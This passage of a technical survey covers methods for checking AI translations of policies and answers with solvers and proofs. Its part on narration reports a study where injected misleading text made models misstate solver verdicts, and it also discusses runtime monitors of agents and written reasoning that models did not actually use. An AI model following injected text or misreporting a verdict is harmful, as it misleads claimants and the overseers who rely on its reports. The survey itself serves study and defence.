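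This procedure flagged 12 of the 64 hemodialysis requirements. After these were rewritten, the translations of each one agreed. This shows that the model translates the new wording consistently, but the translation may still have a meaning that the manufacturer did not intend. The user's review of the rewritten text is the only step that can catch such an error.

The most common translation of a text is not always correct, so choosing it does not replace asking someone what the text means. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) grouped ten translations of each text by logical equivalence. When one group was much larger than the others, it was likely to contain the correct formula, but when the translations were more evenly spread, the correct formula was often in a smaller group.

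### Agreement and shared errors

Comparing translations reveals an error only if at least one translation avoids it. Suppose the agency intended reading A, but the model translates the rule as reading B all five times. The solver then finds no difference between the translations, and well-off carers lose their benefit.

If three translators each made mistakes on 10% of sentences, independently of one another, all three would be wrong together on 0.1%. But if all three mistranslate the same 10% in the same way, they will agree on a wrong formula for each of those sentences. Samples from one model share its training, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Using different models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes.

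Another way to look for disagreement is to have a model translate a rule into logic, translate the formula back into English, and translate that English into logic again. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) takes this approach and uses a solver to compare the two formulas. If they differ, a model acting as a judge decides which of the three translations went wrong first, and the system repairs that one and redoes the later ones. It makes at most three repair attempts per rule.

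They tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The table shows how many rules ended with equivalent formulas.

| Rules and model | No repair | Repair a random stage | Redo everything | Diagnose and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 traffic rules, Claude | 67 | 100 | 97 | 128 |
| 150 traffic rules, GPT | 92 | 118 | 127 | 124 |
| 77 wildlife rules, Claude | 48 | 60 | 63 | 66 |
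| 76 wildlife rules, GPT | 51 | 59 | 65 | 60 |

Diagnosis helped Claude more than it helped GPT, which attributed the fault to the first translation in 83% of attempts on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT did everything else, GPT's totals rose to 136 on traffic rules and 72 on wildlife rules. Claude's small lead on the wildlife rules is less certain, because diagnosis and complete regeneration did equally well on average in two repeat runs.

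These totals measure whether two formulas agree, not whether the first is faithful to the original sentence. The solver compares the first formula with the one produced by translating it into English and back, without using the original sentence. If the last two translations were perfect, every formula would pass, even one unrelated to the original sentence. In the carers example, a model that chooses reading B might put it back into English as "carers and residents are eligible, provided in either case that their income is at most 20,000". This sentence is clear, so the next translation gives B again and the check succeeds. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the same problem occurs when the first translation drops a condition and the last one also omits it.

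A failed round trip is still a useful warning, probably because text that is hard to translate tends to cause errors at more than one stage. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to compare each rule with its back-translation. After full repair, the model classed 15% of the passing rules and 31% of the failing ones as unrelated or contradictory. The figure for passing rules was also 15% before repair, so repairing rules until they agreed did not appear to make agreement less informative. However, the comparison model is unreliable on legal text.

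One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's translations without seeing the solver's verdicts, and found a minor flaw in 1 of the 14 that passed and in 3 of the 11 that failed, but no serious errors. In this small sample, most failures were false alarms about the first translation.

### Reward models that look beyond the verdict

Some developers test a translation by running it and comparing the solver's result with the expected one, but this also misses errors. If a model reverses the comparison in r1, so that only residents with incomes of at least 20,000 qualify under that rule, the rules are still satisfiable and still give the right answer for carers.

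In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, a model that scores outputs, to detect such translations. The model takes a problem and a formula as input and is prompted to output "yes" or "no" on whether the formula correctly formalises the problem. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". To label the training data, they used the solver Z3 to check whether each formula was equivalent to a reference translation. They also added 732 formulas that they had deliberately altered, for instance by reversing a comparison, to change the meaning but keep the expected verdict.

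The main test used 950 translations of 197 problems. Of the translations, 260 gave the expected verdict but were not equivalent to the reference. Singh and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct translation scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The reward model reached 0.961, compared with 0.863 for a vote among five samples. The verdict alone scores 0.5, no better than chance, because every wrong translation in the test set gives the expected verdict. Excluding problems whose text also occurred in the training data lowered the reward model's score only to 0.955.

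On a separate set of 488 translations, round trips scored 0.578 and the reward model's method scored 0.950. A reversed comparison translates easily into English and back, so a low score for round trips on such errors is unsurprising. The reward model takes the original text as input, which the round-trip comparison does not. Its score is still a learned estimate of correctness, which here means equivalence to the reference, so if the reference contains reading B, the model will learn to reject reading A.

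### Formulas that are safe in one direction

When nobody can settle which reading is right, the agency can use both, as it could in the dispute over how to treat a lodger's rent. It can safely pay the people B admits and refuse the people A excludes. It can refer the rest, who are all carers with incomes above 20,000, to an official.

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, generalise this idea. They call a formula sufficient if the policy admits every case the formula admits, and necessary if the formula admits every case the policy admits. A sufficient formula therefore under-approximates the policy, and a necessary one over-approximates it. A rule that the system enforces should be sufficient, while an assumption about someone else's system should be necessary, so that it is no stronger than what the policy guarantees.

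Their method collects candidate translations from a language model, and a solver arranges them in an entailment graph, with an arrow from each stronger formula to every weaker one. The search for the weakest sufficient candidates starts with the strongest and follows the arrows. At each arrow, the search queries a language model, the oracle, about only the cases that the weaker formula adds. To move from B to A, it queries whether the policy makes carers with incomes above 20,000 eligible. If the oracle answers yes, the search moves on to A. Otherwise it stays at B. A similar search in the opposite direction finds the strongest necessary candidates.

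A violation can get through only if the oracle accepts a false step. Acar and Goldweber prove, with a check in Lean, that the selected formulas are otherwise safe, even if the candidates are poor. If the oracle wrongly rejects a step, the result is stricter than necessary but still sufficient. For a benefits agency, however, an overly strict rule also does harm, because it denies or delays payments to people who qualify.

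Experts judged the method's selections for 20 security requirements at Amazon Web Services and found none unsafe. Majority voting made unsafe selections in 5 cases, and asking a model to pick the most consistent candidate did so in 2. Without the graph, the same oracle had to judge each whole formula against the text, and it made unsafe selections in 5 cases and rejected every candidate in another 6. A method that fails 14% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of showing no failures in 20 cases. Acar and Goldweber confirmed 3 unsafe selections on 152 further statements, but they inspected only the cases that another language model had flagged, so there may be more.

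### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS sells a service that applies much of this procedure to business policies. AWS announced the service's general release in August 2025 and promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that AI responses follow a customer's rules (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) presents the research behind it. The details and figures below come from a later version of that paper with the same title, by An, Bayless and colleagues.

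AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a policy in this service as a set of logical rules, a list of variables with descriptions, and optional custom types. To build a policy, the service splits the document into passages, and a language model translates each one into SMT-LIB. The service then combines the results, merging variables that have similar descriptions. The merging deserves attention in review because similar descriptions can belong to different claims, as the two about payslips did.

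The customer can vet the policy in three ways. A linter, which looks for suspicious patterns, reports unused variables, contradictory rules and groups of rules with no connection to each other. The customer can also read the rules, either in SMT-LIB or in English that fixed templates produce, which avoids errors by another language model. Finally, the customer can run tests, each consisting of a question, an answer and an expected result. If a handwritten test fails, the error may lie in the policy or in the translation of the test. The service can also have a solver generate tests directly from the policy. AWS recommends these as the first step after creating a policy. Their logical result is already known, so if the customer expected something else, the policy is at fault. (Choosing tests that cover the most important reasoning paths is a task of its own.)

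Once the policy is ready, the service checks a chatbot's answers against it. Three language models each translate an answer into premises and a claim. The confidence in a translation is the share of models whose translations support the same implication, and by default all three must agree. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains that a translation counts as ambiguous if its confidence is below the customer's threshold.

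The solver then compares the premises and the claim with the policy. The examples in the table assume a policy in which incomes are never negative and a person is eligible exactly when reading A holds.

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | the policy and the premises imply the claim | "You are a carer, so you are eligible." |
| Invalid | they imply that the claim is false | "You are a carer, so you are not eligible." |
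| Satisfiable | they leave the claim open | "You are a resident, so you are eligible." |
| Impossible | the premises contradict the policy | "Your income is −500, so you are eligible." |
| Translation ambiguous | too few translations agree | a sentence with two readings |
| No translations | the vocabulary does not cover the text | "Our office opens at nine." |
| Too complex | the text or its translation is too long | a very long answer |

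The service tests for "impossible" before "valid" because contradictory premises imply every claim. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding* notes that a conflict within the policy can also produce the verdict "impossible". The word "exactly" in the assumed policy matters because SMT solvers do not assume that a statement is false when they cannot prove it. If the policy contained only "if" rules, the solver could never prove that a person is not eligible, and a correct refusal would receive the verdict "satisfiable".

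For a satisfiable claim, the service returns one case where the claim is true and one where it is false. An and colleagues describe a senior who wants to visit a park in the low season with $35.40. A chatbot says this is not enough. The ordinary senior price is $35.75 including tax, but buying 15 discounted credits lowers the total to $35.34, even though using credits also reduces the senior discount. The solver found this combination, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

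### What a soundness percentage measures

An and colleagues report that the service exceeds 99% soundness, meaning that fewer than 1% of all its decisions are wrong "valid" verdicts. A checker that never answered "valid" would score 100% on this measure. Someone who has just received a "valid" verdict needs to know the measured soundness, which is the share of "valid" verdicts that are correct. An and colleagues call this precision.

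The results below come from ConditionalQA-logic, a test set on which each method made 1,689 decisions. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the same statements without a solver. Recall is the share of the 1,131 valid statements that a method accepted.

| Method | Soundness as An and colleagues define it | Measured soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 94.4% (169 of 179) | 14.9% |
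| Service, two of three agree | 99.2% | 93.2% (191 of 205) | 16.9% |
| Service, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% (317 of 344) | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 97.1% | 92.7% (622 of 671) | 55.0% |

In its strictest setting, the service wrongly accepted 10 of the 558 statements that were not valid, while Claude accepted 49. This gives a company that wants as few wrong approvals as possible a reason to prefer the service. But about one in 18 of the service's "valid" verdicts was wrong, and its lead over Claude on that measure could be due to chance. The service also failed to confirm 85% of the valid statements. Its other advantage is that each verdict comes with formulas and rules that a person can inspect, unlike a language model's judgement.

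In abstract interpretation, a sound analysis guarantees its result for every input to the system as modelled. Neither percentage is a guarantee of this kind. The solver's step from formulas to verdict can have one, but the translation into formulas has only an observed error rate, which may differ for another policy, another kind of question or a new version of the language model. The chatbot could also misreport the verdict.

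### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

Test data for autoformalisation has errors of its own. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, audited four benchmarks for translating English into temporal logic, which describes the order and timing of events. In the strictest version of the data they removed 48.43% of the entries:

- 76 test pairs from one benchmark also appeared in its training data.
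- 60 pairs were ambiguous about timing. "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2", for example, may or may not forbid an earlier visit to AP2.
- 18 pairs had wrong or trivial formulas, or formulas whose meaning changed in the version of the logic that Saha and colleagues use.

About half of the removed entries were duplicates and others were merely unsuitable for the chosen logic, so the 48.43% is not an error rate. But it does mean that earlier scores on these benchmarks are hard to interpret. A system trained on the data could learn which reading of "first" the benchmark counts as correct, even though the English is ambiguous.

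The benchmark sentences are also unusually easy. Entries in one benchmark average 9 words, while the sections of Virginia driving law that Saha and colleagues collected average 273. Four language models produced equivalent formulas for 86.7% of the benchmark sentences but only 25.0% of the legal sections. Guidance on benefits is probably more like the driving law than the benchmark sentences.

The researchers' own system, NeuroSTAR, converts competing formulas into automata, simple machines that accept or reject sequences of events. It finds sequences that some formulas accept and others reject, uses a language model to check them against the text, and improves the formulas based on the results. The driving law had no correct formulas to compare against, so the researchers checked a condition that any correct formula must meet. NeuroSTAR's formulas met it for 89 of 106 sections, so they were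 fully correct for at most 89.

### What a reviewer needs to see

The last step depends on a person noticing that the rules do something the policy's writers did not intend. That is difficult when the rules interact, and a language model's explanation may not help. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested models on 587 AWS policies that control access to data. The best model, Grok 3, explained a policy and then rebuilt an equivalent one from its explanation in 93.7% of cases. But when asked whether the policy would allow particular requests, it was right only 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

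Their tool, PolicySummarizer, computes its summary from the policy itself. It builds an automaton that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows and converts it into a pattern, such as one that matches all .mp3 files in a certain folder. A language model simplifies the pattern, and the tool measures how closely the simpler version matches the exact one. If the match falls below a threshold the user sets, the tool shows the exact pattern instead. It can also summarise the difference between two versions of a policy.

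In a user study on reviewing policy changes, participants' accuracy on the hardest sub-task rose from 39% to 93% with PolicySummarizer, and 88% of participants preferred it to reading the policy code. The study covered access rules, so the improvement may be larger or smaller for benefit rules. The simplified summaries are approximate unless the user demands an exact match, so a reviewer could approve a policy that differs slightly from its summary.

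The agency could give its reviewers a similar summary by printing KB-Reducer's label for "pay", which is a list of five cases. An official would notice the missing review condition for emergencies more easily in that list than by tracing r3, r4 and r5.

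## Checking a system's answers, reasoning steps and proofs

A system with correct rules can still give a claimant a wrong answer, or a right answer with a wrong reason. The table lists four ways to check an output, and each establishes more than the one above it. All four depend on translating the English faithfully into logic.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | the answer can be true, given the rules and facts | whether it is true |
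| Entailment | the answer must be true, given the rules and facts | whether the explanation is right |
| Steps | each written step follows from the facts, the rules and earlier steps | whether any unstated premises are true |
| Proof | a small proof checker accepts a complete formal proof | whether the proof is about the right statement |

### Consistent answers and entailed answers

Iris is a carer who is under review and has no emergency. Her file doesn't show whether an officer has cleared her. A chatbot tells her she will receive the benefit. This answer is consistent with r1 to r5, because she gets it under r3 if an officer has cleared her. But the rules don't entail the answer, because if no officer has cleared her, r4 suspends her and she gets nothing.

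A solver can tell these cases apart with two queries per claim. Let K be the facts about Iris together with the rules, written so that "pay" holds exactly when r3 or r5 applies. The solver tests whether K and the claim can both be true, and whether K and the claim's negation can both be true.

| Claim about Iris | Possible with K | Negation possible with K | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| she is eligible | yes | no | entailed |
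| she will receive the benefit | yes | yes | undetermined |
| she is not eligible | no | yes | contradicted |

Amazon's verdicts draw the same distinctions. As in Amazon's checks, the solver should first confirm that K can be true at all.

The agency's own engine would suspend Iris because it uses default negation, which treats a missing clearance as "not cleared", whereas the solver leaves the question open. If the agency records every clearance immediately, the engine is right and the chatbot is wrong. If records arrive late, the chatbot should tell Iris that the answer depends on her clearance.

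### A right answer reached through an invalid step

Ben is a carer and is not under review. A chatbot explains his case like this:

1. Ben is a carer, so he is eligible.
2. Carers are never suspended.
3. So Ben is not suspended, and he will receive the benefit.

The rules entail the final answer, so checking only the answer finds no error. But step 2 is false, because r4 suspends any carer who is under review and not cleared. The same reasoning would lead to the conclusion that Iris will get money, when she may not.

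To find such errors, a step checker usually works as follows:

1. It splits the explanation into steps, each with a claim and the reasons given for it.
2. A language model extracts the premises of each step, which can be facts from the file, rules or earlier steps.
3. The model translates the premises and the claim into logic.
4. A solver tests whether the premises can all be true, and then whether they can be true while the claim is false. If they can't, the step follows.
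5. The checker adds the claim to the premises available to later steps, but only if the step passed.

The solver refutes "carers are never suspended" with the counterexample of a carer under review whom nobody has cleared. This leaves step 3 unsupported, although the checker could still justify the step's conclusion from the fact that Ben is not under review.

The choice of premises determines which errors the checker can find. Suppose the chatbot had written "Ben is a resident, so he is eligible". If the solver receives Ben's whole file, this step passes, because r2 makes him eligible as a carer. If it receives only his residence and the rules, the step fails, because r1 also requires a low income. To detect wrong reasons, a checker therefore has to limit the premises to those the step relies on.

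This strictness causes false alarms, since people and models leave out premises that seem obvious. Many checkers could avoid them by letting the language model supply the missing premises, but if the model adds "carers are never suspended" as background knowledge, the faulty step passes. A reviewer should therefore see every premise that came from neither the file nor the rules.

Checking a model's written reasoning does not show that the model used that reasoning to produce its answer. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) cites experiments in which models often gave the same answer after researchers truncated or corrupted their written steps.

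### Training a model to query the solver

A language model can also write solver queries itself while it works on a problem. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to do this in *Sequent-Prover*. The model writes a complete SMT-LIB program, the solver Z3 runs it, and the model receives the verdict, an example or an error message. It can then revise the program before it answers. To establish that an answer follows from the context, the model has to show that the context can be true and that the context and the negated answer cannot both be true.

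The training data came from a teacher model that attempted each problem several times without seeing the answer. An automatic filter sorted the attempts into three groups. "Gold" attempts reached the right answer and included a nontrivial program that ran, returned a verdict and used the content of the problem. "Silver" attempts reached the right answer with weaker formal support, and the filter rejected the rest. The student model first learned to imitate the gold attempts, then to prefer them to silver or rejected ones at the same problem, so the training discouraged right answers that the solver had not properly supported.

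Ganguly and colleagues tested each model four times on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks.

| Model size | Correct attempts, before and after training | Problems with all four attempts correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 85.6%, 97.0% | 64.1%, 91.7% |
| 9 billion | 94.8%, 97.7% | 85.8%, 93.4% |
| 27 billion | 99.1%, 99.5% | 97.7%, 98.6% |

The smallest model gained most in consistency. Its solver calls per attempt also fell from 4.10 to 2.52, and the share of calls that ended in an error fell from 41.3% to 19.0%.

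These scores are for final answers, which a model can get right with a wrong formalisation, especially in multiple-choice tests. The trained 4-billion-parameter model also did much worse on 1,000 problems from five hard benchmarks, getting 60.3% of attempts right. On the same problems, Ganguly and colleagues found that models trained to imitate whole gold attempts solved 40.9% of problems in all four attempts, compared with 12.6% for models trained only on the answers. Removing the filter's tests for triviality and for use of the problem's content lowered the 40.9% only to 40.3%. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from imitating complete solver sessions.

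Some of the 37 benchmarks contain trivia and medical exam questions. When such a question omits the facts needed to answer it, the model has to supply them, and Z3 cannot determine whether they are true. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic check can certify that a formalisation preserves the meaning of a text. They rely on indirect measures, such as how much of the problem appears in the program.

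### Checking partial reasoning against a policy

If an agent can issue payments, checking its reasoning after it has finished may be too late. The *interwhen* system (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) checks the reasoning while the agent is still working.

Before deployment, a language model reads the policy and writes a small program, called a verifier, for each rule. While the agent works, a separate run of a language model periodically reads the reasoning so far and extracts the values the verifiers need. For a structured tool call, such as a request to issue a payment, ordinary code reads the values directly. Each verifier then returns "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown".

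The verifiers run alongside the agent, so they add almost no time to a run without violations. When a verifier reports a violation, interwhen discards everything the agent has written since the values were extracted, adds an explanation of the error and lets the agent continue from there. It allows five such corrections and then returns no solution. Actions that change records must wait for the verifiers' results.

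Bhat and colleagues tested interwhen on 114 telecom customer-service tasks with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They scored each run on both the final result and the actions taken, then averaged the scores over four runs.

| Source of the verifiers | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 32.2% |
| the user's request | 38.7% |
| the policy | 42.1% |
| the policy and earlier failures | 71.1% |
| the policy, earlier failures and the user's request | 87.7% |

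The policy alone accounted for less than a fifth of the total improvement. Bhat and colleagues read a small number of runs and found requirements that the policy left out or stated wrongly. For example, the policy limited a data top-up to at most 2 GB, but the tasks required exactly 2 GB. Because these corrections came from runs on the benchmark, the highest scores may overstate how well interwhen would work in a new setting. The results still suggest that a company should expect to revise its policy after watching an agent try to follow it.

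Checking partial reasoning helped most where the final check was weak. Bhat and colleagues compared interwhen with a method that applied the same verifiers only to finished answers, allowing each four attempts. On maze problems, interwhen reached 97.9% accuracy and the answer-only method reached 88.8%. The answer-only method generated no more text than the unchecked model, so its final check apparently rejected almost nothing. On a number puzzle where a program can fully check the final equation, both methods reached 99.5%, but interwhen generated about a third less text.

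The results also depend on extracting the right values. In the maze problems, 5 of about 12,000 extracted values were wrong and 15 were missing. Bhat and colleagues use a simple probability model to examine the effect of such errors. At each step, a compliant run breaks the policy with probability δ, and a non-compliant run recovers with probability γ. In the long run, the probability of being compliant is

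γ / (γ + δ)

With verification, a compliant run stays compliant with probability a, and a non-compliant run recovers with probability b:

a = β′(1 − δ) + (1 − β′)φ_safe

b = βφ_fix + (1 − β)γ

β is the probability of detecting a violation, and β′ is the probability of not raising a false alarm about a compliant run. A run stays compliant after a false alarm with probability φ_safe, and feedback repairs a real violation with probability φ_fix. The long-run probability of compliance is b / (1 − a + b).

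For two telecom rules, Bhat and colleagues estimated δ = 0.45 and γ = 0, with perfect detection and repair. With these values, the formulas give a long-run compliance of 0% without verification and 69% with it. In the actual runs, which were short, compliance with these rules rose from 62% to 100%. Under the formulas, false alarms can matter more than missed violations, because a missed violation only loses a chance to improve the run, while feedback from a false alarm can make a correct run go wrong.

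When a value is missing, a verifier returns "unknown" and interwhen lets the agent continue. In this respect, interwhen tests consistency, not entailment. If the agency used it and the agent tried to pay Iris, the verifier for r3 would return "unknown" because it had no value for whether she was cleared, and the payment would go ahead. The agency could prevent this by treating "unknown" as a reason to stop a payment.

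### Checking plans against an ontology

The VIRF planner, described by Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, stops when information is missing. It plans household tasks for a robot and checks the plans against an ontology, a formal description of kinds of objects, their properties and the rules that connect them. The ontology is written in OWL 2, which treats a statement as unknown when nothing proves or refutes it.

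In VIRF, a language model generates a plan, and a logical reasoner simulates it and classifies it as safe, unsafe or unknown. If the result is unknown, VIRF prompts the user for the missing fact. If the plan is unsafe, VIRF uses the reasoner's proof to explain the danger, for instance that the pot is metal, the microwave is on and the combination can cause sparks. The language model then revises the plan.

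Wu and colleagues compared VIRF with simpler planners on SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks.

| Planner | Hazardous plans | Tasks completed | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| no safety rules | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
| safety rules in the prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
| VIRF without explanations | 0.0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| VIRF | 0.0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

Putting the rules in the prompt removed most hazards, and verification removed the rest. Without the explanations, the planner gave up on many tasks it could have done safely.

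The 0% figure depends on both the rules and the facts. When VIRF used only the rules that a language model drafted from safety documents and an expert reviewed, 11.0% of plans were hazardous. With only the manually written rules, 1.0% were hazardous. Wu and colleagues warn that VIRF cannot protect against risks that the rules do not cover.

The experiment took its facts from scene descriptions that people had verified by hand. VIRF's own perception system was only 76.3% accurate in a separate test on 30 scenes. Wu and colleagues also tested VIRF with deliberately faulty descriptions, such as one that listed an object as both plastic and metal, and it asked for clarification every time. But if the perception system records a metal pot only as plastic, the description contains no contradiction, so the reasoner cannot detect the error.

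### When the model misreports the verdict

A solver's verdict usually reaches the user through a language model, which can easily misreport it because of how verdicts are worded. For example, to prove that Ben will receive a benefit, the solver shows that the rules, the facts and the statement "Ben will not receive the benefit" cannot all be true. It then returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), which in this case means that he will receive it.

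Huang and Deng call this last step narration. They gave five open language models, each with 8 to 20 billion parameters, verdicts on small logical formulas and asked the models to state the conclusion. A separate check had confirmed every verdict. Under neutral conditions, four of the models made no mistakes and Llama 3.1 8B made four.

Huang and Deng then added misleading text to the material that the models read alongside the verdict. The models now stated the opposite of the correct conclusion in 61% of 480 trials, ranging from 28% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 91% for gpt-oss-20B. A warning that the surrounding material was untrusted and the verdict authoritative reduced the overall rate to 14%. When they wrote misleading text to counter this warning, the rate was 43% for one version and 22% for another.

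To catch every error, a program has to compare the model's conclusion with the solver's actual verdict. In 57% of the wrong answers given without the warning, the model reported the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. Comparing only the reported verdict with the actual one would miss all of these errors, while comparing only the conclusion with the reported verdict would miss the other 43%, in which the model misreported the verdict and drew a conclusion that matched its misreport.

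A program that can make this comparison can already compute the right conclusion, so the simplest remedy is to print the conclusion from the verdict. The agency could use a fixed sentence for each outcome and let the language model write only the explanation. This works only if the verdict determines the answer. The explanation also needs its own check, because it could contradict the conclusion.

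Huang and Deng did not test the largest commercial models, which may resist misleading text better. They also used only yes-or-no questions, so they did not measure how often models distort more complicated findings.

### What a checked Lean proof establishes

The strongest check requires a complete formal proof. In the proof assistant Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Lean's kernel is a small program that checks by fixed rules whether the expression has the right type. The result does not depend on how the proof was found, so nobody has to trust a language model to use a proof it wrote.

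The kernel does not check whether the statement and its assumptions are the intended ones. The following Lean code appears to prove that the agency never pays a suspended claimant, although under r5 it pays Cleo, who is suspended. A `Claimant` is a record of the six yes-or-no facts, and `eligible` encodes r1 and r2.

```
def suspended (c : Claimant) : Bool :=
  c.underReview && !c.cleared

def pay (c : Claimant) : Bool :=
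  (eligible c && !suspended c) || c.emergency

axiom review_ends_emergency (c : Claimant) :
  suspended c = true → c.emergency = false

theorem never_pays_suspended (c : Claimant)
    (h : suspended c = true) : pay c = false := by
  simp [pay, h, review_ends_emergency c h]
```

The kernel accepts this proof because of the added axiom that suspended people never have emergencies. Cleo's record contradicts that axiom, and Lean can prove anything from a contradiction. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. Lean's standard mathematics uses three axioms, so a reviewer can quickly spot any others. The list also shows any use of `sorry`, a placeholder for an unfinished part of a proof.

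A wrong statement is harder to find. Suppose the author deletes the axiom and instead adds the condition "c has no emergency" to the theorem. The proof is now correct and uses no suspicious axioms, but the theorem is weaker than the agency's policy. A mistake in a definition can do similar harm. If `suspended` were always false, the theorem would hold because it would apply to nobody. Someone who knows the policy therefore has to read the statement and every definition it uses. Models may not often exploit such mismatches between theorem and policy. Huang and Deng cite a study of 303 logic problems in which models preferred reporting failure to forcing an unfaithful proof, even when the prompts encouraged the latter.

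Bhat and colleagues also tried Lean for interwhen's verifiers. A language model wrote the verifiers, a formal specification of the policy, and proofs that the verifiers match the specification. On the telecom tasks, these verifiers scored 83.8%, close to the 87.7% for verifiers that people had validated by hand. A person has to review only the specification, but that review is essential. If the specification wrongly allowed "at most 2 GB", the verifier would be proved to match the wrong rule.

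The same division of labour applies when a language model writes a mathematical manuscript and a Lean proof of its result. If Lean's kernel accepts the proof, mathematicians can concentrate on checking its statement, definitions and axioms. Without a formal proof, they have to check the whole argument.

The amount of work depends on how much of the subject Lean's mathematical library already covers. The library defines the Riemann zeta function, for example, but a theorem in a less fully covered field may need many new definitions. An error in one of them could turn a hard theorem into an easy one. Readers also have to compare the manuscript with the Lean code, because the kernel does not check the prose, which could describe a stronger result than the code proves.

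Formal proofs can also be too long for anyone to learn from. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, Xie and Wang (2026) describe a short Rust program for which Z3's proof has 10,003 lines. About 82% of the proof is low-level detail, such as showing that a value equals itself. Their tool uses language models to turn such proofs into readable steps, which added 82 lines to this program. A Rust verifier confirms that the new steps are valid, but only language models judge whether they cover all of Z3's important reasoning, so they may leave some of it out.

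### Language models as abstract interpreters

Researchers can also ask a language model to perform the analysis itself, rather than use an analyser to check the model's reasoning. Mitchell, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can LLMs Formally Reason as Abstract Interpreters for Program Analysis?*, using 22 C programs from SV-COMP 2019, a competition for verification tools. The model had to give an interval for each variable at every point in a program. A conventional verifier then checked whether the intervals included every value that could occur.

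Mitchell and colleagues tried two methods. In one, the model worked through the program's structure statement by statement. In the other, it wrote an equation for each point in the program and solved the equations by iteration. The table shows how many of the 22 programs each model analysed without any unsound result, counted from their reported scores for each program.

| Model | Following the structure | Solving equations |
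|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 8 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 10 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 7 | 6 |

The models usually wrote the right equations but had trouble solving them, often because they did not recognise that the results had stopped changing. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores say little about current ones. The kinds of error are of more lasting interest:

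- Some models forgot an operation. GPT-4o left out widening after a long iteration. Gemini applied the condition "at most 9" to the interval [0, 0] and got [0, 9], which is imprecise but still sound.
- Some mixed up the order of operations. In a program with six nested loops, DeepSeek-R1, which Mitchell and colleagues tested separately, applied operations before the statements they belonged to.
- Some took short cuts and gave a result that the prescribed steps could not have produced.

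A model can skip the iteration and still give a useful result. For the hardship balance from the first section, it might write immediately that the balance is a multiple of 100 between 0 and 1,000, which is true. A conventional analyser can confirm this by applying a single abstract step, which leaves the description unchanged. That is enough to show that the description is sound, however the model arrived at it.

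If the model proposes only the interval [0, 1,000], the same step gives [0, 1,099] and the check fails, even though the interval is correct. An unhelpful proposal can cause a false alarm but not a false proof. Without the final check, the model's result isn't guaranteed to be correct, even if its written steps closely resemble abstract interpretation.

### Arranging a model's judgements in a lattice

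Some questions have no conventional check. For example, the evidence on whether an outside software library has a security flaw may be in manuals and security notices instead of the source code. For such questions, Mitchell and Wang (2026) propose *Agentic Interpretation*, which uses the structure of static analysis to organise a language model's judgements.

The method divides a question into smaller claims and records the evidence for and against each one separately. Each kind of evidence can be absent, weak or strong, so a claim has one of nine states. These states form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two elements have a least element above both. Combining "weak support, no refutation" with "no support, strong refutation" gives "weak support, strong refutation". The nine states resemble the four statuses that Alglave and Cousot use for claims, but they also record how strong the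 evidence is.

A conventional program keeps a list of parts of the system to examine. For each part, the language model receives the relevant code and earlier findings, looks for evidence and returns an assessment. The program combines this assessment with the part's previous one. If the result has changed, the program re-examines any parts that depend on that part.

Mitchell and Wang illustrate this with an invented money-transfer service that uses one outside library to read requests and another to verify signatures. A general search first finds weak support for the claim that the reading library is safe. The model then finds that the service's own code does not validate the fields it uses, which casts doubt on how the parts work together. This prompts a more specific search, which finds strong evidence against the reading library. The results stop changing after 12 steps, by which point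 the analysis has found strong evidence that the service does not meet its security goal.

As in abstract interpretation, the program is guaranteed to terminate, provided that every query to the model returns an answer. Each measure of strength can rise at most twice, so a claim can change at most four times, and the seven claims in the example can change at most 28 times in total. The program re-examines a part only after a change, so the number of re-examinations is also limited.

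Mitchell and Wang's proposal is not sound in the way interval analysis is. In interval analysis, each description stands for a set that includes every value the program can produce. "Strong support" reflects only what the model found and how it judged it, and the model may have overlooked a security notice. The combination rule also never lowers an assessment, so a mistaken report of strong support stays in the record, although later evidence against the claim can appear beside it. Mitchell and Wang describe the proposal as work in progress and have not yet implemented or evaluated it.

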